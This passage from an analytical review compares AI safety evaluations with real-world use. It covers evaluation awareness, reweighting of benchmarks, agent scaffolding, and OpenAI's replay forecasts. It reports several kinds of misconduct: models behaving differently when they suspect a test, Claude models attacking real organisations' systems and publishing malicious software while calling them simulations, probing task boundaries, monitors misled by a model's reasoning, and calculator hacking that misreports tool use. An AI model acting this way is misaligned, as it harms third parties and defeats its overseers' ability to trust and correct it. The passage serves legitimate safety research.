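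A fair comparison would need an estimate of how long a person would have taken to do the work in each real session. METR (2026) has tried this with transcripts from coding agents, dividing the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with it. In Anthropic's pilot for outside researchers, METR also found that Claude's estimates of task length correlated with the times developers had taken. Researchers could use such estimates to express the difficulty of ordinary sessions in the same unit as METR's tests.

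Field studies have also found that test results can misjudge how useful a system is, though the best-known example, a trial METR ran in early 2025, is out of date. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes software for detecting sepsis whose developer reported accuracy scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. In an outside hospital system it scored 0.63. The paper also describes the METR trial, in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools after predicting that they would be 24 percent faster. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the original group took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits 4 percent less, though neither result ruled out no effect. METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low, because 30 to 50 percent of the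 programmers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, avoids that problem by giving everyone the same task. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The slowdown found in early 2025 is therefore no guide to current tools, but the pilot cannot show how much time either model saves over working without AI, because it only compared the two models.

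### Why users may meet weak spots more often than an average suggests

Even an accurate average can mislead a user if a model's abilities are uneven. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains why using a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The short spans are firm, and the long ones sag. An engineer who averages the span lengths gets 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the walk on long spans, so the average length of the span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

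In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and similar tasks are close together. The AI model knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Gans assumes that the right answer drifts at random along the line, so an estimate becomes less reliable further from a known point. For a task at distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is

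**σ² = *d*(*X* − *d*) / *X***

This is zero at both ends of the gap and peaks at *X*/4 in the middle. Its average over the gap is *X*/6, so longer gaps mean larger errors.

Suppose there are λ known points per unit of length, placed at random. The average gap is then 1/λ. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, in proportion to the gap's length, so the average gap around a task is

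**E[*X*²] / E[*X*] = (2/λ²) / (1/λ) = 2/λ**

where E means the average over all gaps. The user's expected error is a sixth of this, or 1/(3λ). Someone who started from the average gap would calculate 1/(6λ), half the true figure.

Adding knowledge reduces the errors but does not remove this discrepancy. If the model knows twice as many points, the bridge's spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80 percent of the time on the longer spans. Gans suggests that this helps explain why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores improve.

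The discrepancy matters when someone is deciding whether to rely on the model. If a walker can accept an average span of at most 6 metres, the engineer's average of 5 metres looks safe, but the walker should refuse to cross because the average she experiences will be 6.8 metres. If she could see which spans were short, she could use only those. Similarly, an AI model that reliably warned users about uncertain answers could be useful to someone who would otherwise be right to reject it.

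How far a real benchmark misleads depends on how its designers choose the questions. The same bridge gives very different averages:

| How the tester picks places on the bridge | Average span |
|---|---|
| Nine in ten from short spans | 2.6 metres |
| Equal numbers from short and long spans | 5 metres |
| In proportion to length, as a walker meets them | 6.8 metres |
| Nine in ten from long spans | 7.4 metres |

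A benchmark of familiar exam questions might resemble the first row, because models have seen so much similar material in training. A set of prompts that testers chose for their difficulty would resemble the last row and make the model look worse than it is in use. Gans's doubling applies when an evaluator weights every gap equally, regardless of how many tasks it contains. A representative sample of users' tasks would remove the discrepancy.

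The model also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, whereas real users choose what to delegate. They may learn to avoid the AI's weak spots, although Gans shows that this can take a long time when tasks vary in many ways. Or they may turn to AI most often for unusual problems they cannot solve themselves, which could be where it is weakest.

Gans does not test his theoretical argument on records of use. To test it, a researcher would need to know the model's error rate on many narrow types of task and how often users bring each type. Usage studies provide rough frequencies by topic, but a topic can be far too broad. Two requests for the same kind of spreadsheet formula may fall under the same topic even if the model reliably gets one right and the other wrong.

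## Whether a model behaves the same in a test and in use

Reweighting test results to match the mix of tasks in ordinary use works only if *m(s)*, the rate of misbehaviour for each type of case, is the same in the test and in use. The rate may differ because the model detects that it is being tested, or because other conditions differ, such as a different answer format, a user with little money, or a colleague who has stopped checking the model's work.

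### How easily models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that it was probably being tested, in three ways. They compared real ChatGPT conversations with conventional tests. Some tests measured ability, using competition mathematics or coding tasks. Others were alignment tests, which check for behaviour the developer did not intend, such as scheming or cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution.

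For the first measure, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete record and classified it as ordinary use or an evaluation. For the second, an AI monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process.

| Measure | Real conversations | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
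|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy labels the record a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% | 98.9–100% |
| The model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% | None found |
| The model reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 61.9–76.0% | At least 0.84% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious cues, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Most of its false alarms were conversations in which people were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

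The first row shows how much evidence a test leaves for a model that looks for it. The researchers asked the copy to decide whether each record came from a test, and they showed it the whole record. A model in the middle of a task has neither advantage, so it may recognise fewer tests than the copy did. The figure in the second row could be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

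Tests can be less conspicuous than this. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the next reply in earlier real conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in ordinary use.

### From recognising a test to acting differently

A model that recognises every test can still behave the same way in all of them. Let *r* be the share of cases that a model takes for tests. Let *m*₁ be its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and *m*₀ its rate in the cases it takes for real. If nothing else differs between test and use, then

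**rate in use − rate in test = (*r* in test − *r* in use) × (*m*₀ − *m*₁)**

The OpenAI experiment mainly concerns the first bracket. Suppose that three invented models recognise 99 percent of tests and also mistake 5 percent of real conversations for tests, roughly as the separate copy did:

| | Misbehaviour when it suspects a test | Misbehaviour otherwise | Rate in tests | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
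| Model C | 0.1% | 2% | 0.12% | 1.9% |
| Model D | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Model E | 2% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Testers usually worry about Model C, since it misbehaves 16 times as often in use as in tests. Model D recognises tests just as easily, but it misbehaves equally often in tests and in use. Model E behaves worse when it thinks a conversation isn't real, so it misbehaves ten times as often in tests as in use. But half of its misbehaviour in use comes from the 5 percent of real conversations that it mistakes for tests.

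Anthropic uses a single measure of whether a model recognises a test and whether this affects its behaviour. In its audits of new models, an investigator examines the model's internal activity with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because Model C and Model E could both have scored 43 percent.

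To estimate how much a model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested, researchers have to change what it believes about its situation and measure what it does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They found that awareness of an alignment test made models less likely to take covert actions, and unawareness made them more likely to. They had also trained models not to scheme, and could not rule out that some of the resulting improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

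Williams and colleagues provide weaker evidence in the same direction. Their AI monitors read another model's reasoning and judged that awareness of being tested affected its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. These judgements cannot show what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test.

### Real systems mistaken for simulations

In 2026 several Claude models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a much longer assessment. All four happened in security exercises built by the same outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet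 access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. The incidents occurred across seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation while it published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed the software. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised it had reached a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part, because its name nearly matched that of the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but in most reruns it carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but another fault prevented it from ending the task.

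In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. By September, it had decided it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had separate copies of Mythos 5 judge each piece of output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged that 79 percent of the output probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning for only 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing its task.

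Training may have encouraged this. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. However, Anthropic did not find a definite cause.

Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. The tests were also of little use for an important choice during training. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that taught it to accept failure when something legitimately blocked a task, and another without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic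 released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

### Changing the evidence and measuring the response

To find out what had driven the models' actions, Anthropic went back to points in the transcripts just before harmful steps. Researchers changed what the model had been told or shown, then let it continue while another Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems.

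| Model | What the researchers added | Carried on without it | Carried on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, immediately before the action | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was a real business | 69% | 67% |
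| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction in the user's turn forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

In the first experiment, the added signs raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it acted on the target just as often. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of reruns. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof made no difference, but it did respond to being told that it had no permission.

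These results make it risky to treat a model's stated awareness as a measure of how much a test has distorted its behaviour. Mythos 5's stated belief changed greatly while its actions stayed the same. Its statements also depended on who might read them. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether it was having a real impact, it acknowledged possible harm 13 percent of the time. This rose to 27 percent when they described the question as a private note.

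The cause of the behaviour is still hard to isolate. The reruns began partway through a long task, after the model had committed to a plan, and Anthropic suspects that this commitment affected how it interpreted new evidence. The reminder became less effective over three turns, which supports that explanation. A model that saw the same evidence at the start might have acted on it. Telling a model that a system is live may also imply that the system is off limits, so the statement that stopped Mythos 5 could have worked partly as an instruction. The experiments concern a small number of unusual transcripts, from exercises in which the models were supposed to attack something.

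Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as a complete simulation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. An AI auditor was trying to bring out misbehaviour, so these rates do not estimate how often it happens in use. In every harmful run, the model had described the system, or at least the people and organisations in it, as not real.

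The model was right that it was in a simulation. But a tester wants to know what it would do if it mistook a real system for a simulated one, and cannot safely let it attack a real system to find out. The newer models may have become more careful about real harm, or they may be less inclined to conclude that they are in a simulation. Anthropic found some support for both explanations, since the newer models reached that conclusion less often and also did less harm when they reached it.

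The same uncertainty affects a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. By October, AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they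 were aware of the test. The improvement should carry over to deployment if it came from training, but it may not if the models only recognised the test.

Anthropic has become less confident in its own assessments as a result. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", citing the company's uncertainty after the incidents. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

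Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to attack anything and other safeguards are running. That is probably right for the most serious actions, but milder versions also occur outside security exercises. Anthropic gave its models simulated software and data engineering tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Everyday tasks can also be blocked, for example when Claude Code lacks a password it needs. Claude should ask for it, and a developer could use its records to check how often an agent looks for a workaround instead.

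### Answer format and agent software

A safety score can change even if the model suspects nothing, because the test presents the task differently from a product. Most safety benchmarks send a question straight to the model, and many ask it to choose from a list of answers. In products, models often run inside agent software, or a scaffold, which may add steps of reasoning or divide a task among several calls to the model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, separated the effects of format and software in an experiment with five models and five benchmarks, three of which measured safety. Each cell of the table covers 1,100 answers and gives the number that were safe or correct:

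| | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Question sent directly to the model | 772 (70%) | 843 (77%) |
| Question sent through agent software | 772 (70%) | 837 (76%) |

The software passed the whole question to three workers (separate calls to the model) and combined their answers, which made almost no difference. Removing the answer options raised the score by 6 or 7 percentage points. Open-ended questions raised scores by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but lowered them by 9.2 points on a general knowledge test included for comparison.

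This does not prove that models are less biased or less flattering when they answer freely, because some of the difference may come from the grading. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge graded the open-ended ones. Gringras found that identifying refusals by keyword instead of with the judge would have changed four of five exploratory findings and reversed some of them.

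The main study was much larger, with 60,112 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. Two of the three kinds of agent software it tested changed the overall safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate workers, and combines the results in a final step. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 contained lists of options before the split, but at most five of the inputs to any one worker did. The workers were therefore answering an open-ended question, and the final step had to turn their answers into a choice from a list the workers had not seen. A developer who looked only at the original question and the final answer would not notice that the workers' questions had lost their options.

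The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, which average to a one-point improvement. Across the whole study, agent software explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in results, compared with 15.1 percent for the choice of benchmark. The effect could still be large for a particular product, such as one that runs Opus 4.6 with map-reduce.

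Gringras concludes that developers should test each model in the exact configuration they plan to use. He also estimated how reliably a single combined safety score would rank the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether the score is useless or very good. One of the tested models, Opus 4.6, helped build the software for the experiment. The map-reduce result held when Gringras left that model out, but a replication with independently built software would make it more convincing.

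All of these benchmarks consist of questions. They show that how a question reaches the model can change the answer, but they provide little evidence about how an agent's behaviour changes when it gets permission to delete files or send emails.

### The same answer for different users

Sometimes a model gives the same answer in a test and in use, but the consequences differ. Advice to put spare savings towards a debt may be sensible for someone with a secure salary but dangerous for someone who will need the money for rent. A tester who doesn't know who is asking has to judge the advice for an imagined average person.

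Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much safety ratings change when the rater knows the user's circumstances. They wrote questions about health and money based on Reddit posts and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as income, debt, illness and isolation. An AI judge rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a profile and once with one.

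| User's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | About 4 for health, about 5 for money |
| High | 5 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. The ratings made without profiles were therefore about right or slightly too low for the least vulnerable users, and much too high for the most vulnerable.

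Users can tell the model about themselves, and a test might capture this by including such details in its prompts. Kempermann and colleagues tried adding one, three or five facts about the user. For highly vulnerable users, the answers' rating rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating from a judge who had no profile. Ratings did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention. On average, the two lists shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health questions and 3.75 for questions about money.

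The exact ratings may be unreliable because nobody checked the AI judge against human experts. After reading about someone's debts and illnesses, the judge might mark an answer down even if the advice is safe. The users' lists record what people said they would disclose, which may differ from what they disclose in real conversations. The study also used single questions, so the models couldn't ask for more information, and it left out the memory features that let some products recall earlier conversations. Follow-up questions and memory could each narrow the gap.

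These results complicate the formula for the overall rate of misbehaviour. Types of cases based only on the wording of a request are too broad if the same answer is safe for one user and harmful to another. A developer would also have to include the user's circumstances in the types, but usage studies can estimate how common those circumstances are only if users mention them.

### A person and a model checking the same work

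Tests also tend to leave out the people who work with a model. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that this can make a model look more dangerous than it is in use. The paper responds to a laboratory safety benchmark whose designers judged current models unsafe for laboratory work because none identified more than 70 percent of hazards. Radpour argues that a laboratory should compare a researcher working alone with a researcher working with a model.

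Suppose that a researcher spots 80 percent of hazards and a model spots 70 percent. A hazard gets through only if both miss it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of that is

**0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06**

The pair therefore catches 94 percent of hazards, 14 percentage points more than the researcher alone. The benefit is larger when the researcher is tired. If she spots only half the hazards on a night shift, the pair catches 85 percent, since both miss only 15 percent (0.50 × 0.30). By this calculation, a model that fails the benchmark could prevent most of the oversights in a laboratory.

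The calculation depends on independence, which is unlikely to hold exactly. Some hazards are hard for anyone to notice, and a model that learned from people's writing may overlook what people seldom write about. If *h* is the researcher's chance of missing a hazard, *a* is the model's, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

**chance that both miss = *ha* + ρ√(*h*(1 − *h*)*a*(1 − *a*))**

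Of 100 hazards, the researcher misses 20. The next table keeps the model's overall miss rate at 30 percent and varies only how many of those 20 it also misses:

| Share of the researcher's misses that the model also misses | Correlation (ρ) | Hazards that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 10 |
| 75% | 0.49 | 15 |
| 100% | 0.76 | 20 |

A correlation of about 0.5 more than doubles the number of hazards that get through, and at the highest possible correlation the model adds nothing. A benchmark that tests the model alone cannot distinguish between these cases, because the model scores 70 percent in each.

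If the model and the researcher miss the same hazards, the benefit of using the model can disappear, but the pair will still do no worse than the researcher alone. The pair can do worse only if the model changes how she works. Suppose she comes to rely on it, acts on all its warnings, and looks only briefly at everything else. Of the 30 hazards the model misses, she now catches only a quarter, so 22 or 23 get through, compared with 20 when she worked alone. She has to catch at least a third of the hazards the model misses to do as well as she did without it.

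She might also trust the model too little. If she dismisses half of its correct warnings about hazards she has missed, 13 hazards get through instead of 6. False alarms make her more likely to dismiss correct warnings, so they may do more harm than the "operational friction" Radpour describes.

Radpour accepts that the benefit depends on whether people act on the warnings. He calls correlated errors the most dangerous case but gives no figures for them. The clinical evidence he cites is encouraging, but it also shows that a second check can leave many mistakes in place. In one study, AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent, which is still more than half the original rate.

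Anthropic's investigation contains a clear example of correlated errors between two AI systems, in which a model's mistaken account of its situation misled the monitor meant to check it. The company tested whether one of its monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described everything as a simulation. It flagged about half when researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results.

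Hiding the reasoning is not always the right choice. In the incident involving the internal research model, the monitor flagged the behaviour only because the model had written that it was causing harm. A more dependable check would use evidence that the model did not produce, such as the database records on the online shop's improved approval screen.

A laboratory could measure how often people and a model miss the same hazards by planting known ones and recording which ones each missed. But people also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. A researcher who expects planted hazards will probably look harder than she would on an ordinary night shift, so the experiment could make her and the model together seem safer than they are.

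## Whether examining ordinary use finds problems that tests miss

In deployment simulation, OpenAI replays ordinary chatbot conversations, which people had without expecting them to be used as tests, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. The model seldom identifies the exchange as a test.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to compare three phone contracts, received a table, and then asked which would be cheapest over two years. Williams and colleagues describe five steps for turning such conversations into a forecast about the next model.

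They draw user messages at random from recent traffic, so that each kind of request is about as common in the sample as in use. They delete everything in the conversation after the chosen message, and the new model answers that message in a copy of the product's environment. It writes only one reply, because simulating longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

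In the third step, an automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add anything important to their list and fix the instructions for an AI grader, which labels each reply. They use the share of replies with a given label as their forecast. If the grader finds that 20 replies in 100,000 claim work the model has not done, the researchers expect the same rate after release. Finally, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

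Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content or conduct that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or encouraging a user's emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing the result of a search.

The sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, coding agents, other companies' products and conversations with attached files. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how an office assistant that edits a company's spreadsheets would behave.

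Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all invented search results in both sets of conversations, the forecast could match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For changes of at least 1.5 times, the replays usually predicted the direction correctly. They were right in 92 percent of the 13 cases involving disallowed content, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. Across all tracked categories, including those without Challenging Prompts, the replays were right for 84 percent of changes of that size.

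Before a launch, though, nobody knows which changes will turn out to be large. Over all 27 comparisons, the replays were right in 20 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. For the 14 smaller changes, Challenging Prompts did slightly better, with nine right against eight. A developer would get more use from knowing how often the replays were right when they predicted a large change. Based on the rates in the paper, they predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10.

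Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 included some very good ones and some very bad ones. These are the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
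| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where misreported tool results became three times as common and the forecast was within 5 percent of the new rate. In the last row, the researchers expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

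A simple way to judge the forecasts is to compare them with the assumption that nothing will change. The replays did not beat this assumption overall. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If *N* is the number of replies, *K* the number that misbehave in a given way, and *p* the forecast rate, then

**penalty = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N***

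The replays had a lower penalty than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but a slightly higher penalty on average. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the replays about two thirds of the time (*p* = 0.66).

The average depends heavily on a few categories, because missing a rate by a given factor counts ten times as much for a behaviour that is ten times as common. The replays did much better than last month's rates on misreported tool results, but worse by almost the same amount on untrue facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining loss. With so few categories deciding the result, it is only weak evidence that the replays are useless, and no evidence that they are better than last month's rates. The replays beat last month's rates in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least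 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

The timing of the forecasts matters too. The researchers registered their first set on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release they made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the methods they were comparing against. The results changed each time:

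| Forecasts | *p*-value against the old rates | *p*-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

OpenAI described the GPT-5.4 predictions as "pre-registered" when it announced the method in June. That is accurate for both the March and April forecasts, but only the March forecasts were complete before release, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. Nobody on the team could have fitted the April forecasts to the outcomes, so they are still a reasonable test of the improved method, though they don't show how well a developer would have done at launch.

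### Why the large errors happened

A forecast can be wrong because people bring the new model different requests, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. The requests then matched the kind the model received in real use, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the replay.

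Most of the large errors came from the replay. A perfect copy of the product would have reduced the largest error for GPT-5.4 from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a copy of their own product more easily than predict what people will ask next year.

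However, changes in what people ask may become more important. The four models were close relatives in similar products, and old conversations contain few requests for things that only a very different model could do. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for the same model than between one model and the next. Updates to the product's instructions explain some of this variation. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

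### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, the behaviour with the worst forecast, is also the best evidence that ordinary conversations can reveal something new. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. This first appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its developers intended.

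Suppose a user asks for the cost of 37 software licences at $23.40 each. The model enters the multiplication in the browser tool and replies that it has looked into the matter and the total is $865.80. The user gets a quick answer that appears researched, and has no reason to complain. The total is right, so a tester who checked only the arithmetic would give the model full marks. But the model did not search for anything, which could matter when the user asks a question that requires a search, such as whether the price has changed.

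A tester could easily write a test for calculator hacking after hearing about it, but would be unlikely to think of it beforehand. According to Williams and colleagues, their automated audit would have found it if they had replayed GPT-5's conversations using GPT-5.1 before the release. The older conversations only had to contain the kinds of requests that led the new model to do it, not examples of the hacking itself.

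This is only one success, and the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they tested whether the audit would find it. It was also the most common misaligned behaviour they tracked. The same audit could have missed a rarer or subtler fault. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours already on its list if they occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

The search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour, as predicted. This is a weak test of the replays, because there was no known new behaviour for the audit to miss. If AI auditors overlook some kind of deception in both the replays and real use, the comparison will still look like a success.

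### Replaying work that uses tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since. Running an unreleased agent on the live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. When the agent tried to open a file or run a program, the simulator, GPT-5.4, wrote what the computer would have returned.

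The simulating model had four kinds of help. It could look at the record of the original task, so a command that had failed the first time could fail again. It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time and could actually run many commands on it. It could also search a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and had read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a third model one real and one simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. The model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without the four kinds of help and 49.5 percent of the time with all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This is a substantial improvement, because the judge could clearly recognise a poor simulation. But the judge, like the simulator, was based on GPT-5.4 and might miss mistakes that an experienced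 engineer would notice.

GPT-5.4 misbehaved at roughly the same rates when it replayed its own tasks as it had in the original work, which is a better sign. Forecasting a new model's behaviour is a harder test, because the record of the original task becomes less useful once the new agent takes different steps. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, so the method does not always produce reassuring results about the next model.

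OpenAI used a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks when it released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result supports a broader claim than the tests on difficult requests do, because it concerns work that staff had actually assigned. But it covers only one company's staff, who probably give agents different work and permissions than an accountant or a school administrator would.

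### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers usually cannot obtain a developer's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether the older public conversations in WildChat could replace them. They replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three newer models and compared the resulting rates with those models' rates in real use.

The forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Although WildChat's conversations are with models that OpenAI has long since replaced, the WildChat forecasts identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing.

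Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and described its weaknesses in more detail. About two thirds of the conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consist of a single greeting. In six categories connected with agents' work, including misreported tool results and false claims to have finished a task, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. However, WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to real use, so this weakness does not affect every behaviour that involves a tool.

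Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning, which can reveal that it knows a statement is false. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This is understandable, because a confident wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

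With a collection like WildChat, an outside group can compare released models and look for fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary chats. But it needs the developer's records of real use to confirm its estimates, and it needs access from the developer to test an unreleased model. The accuracy figures above exist only because OpenAI compared the public forecasts with its own private data. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other developers' models, since all its conversations were with ChatGPT.

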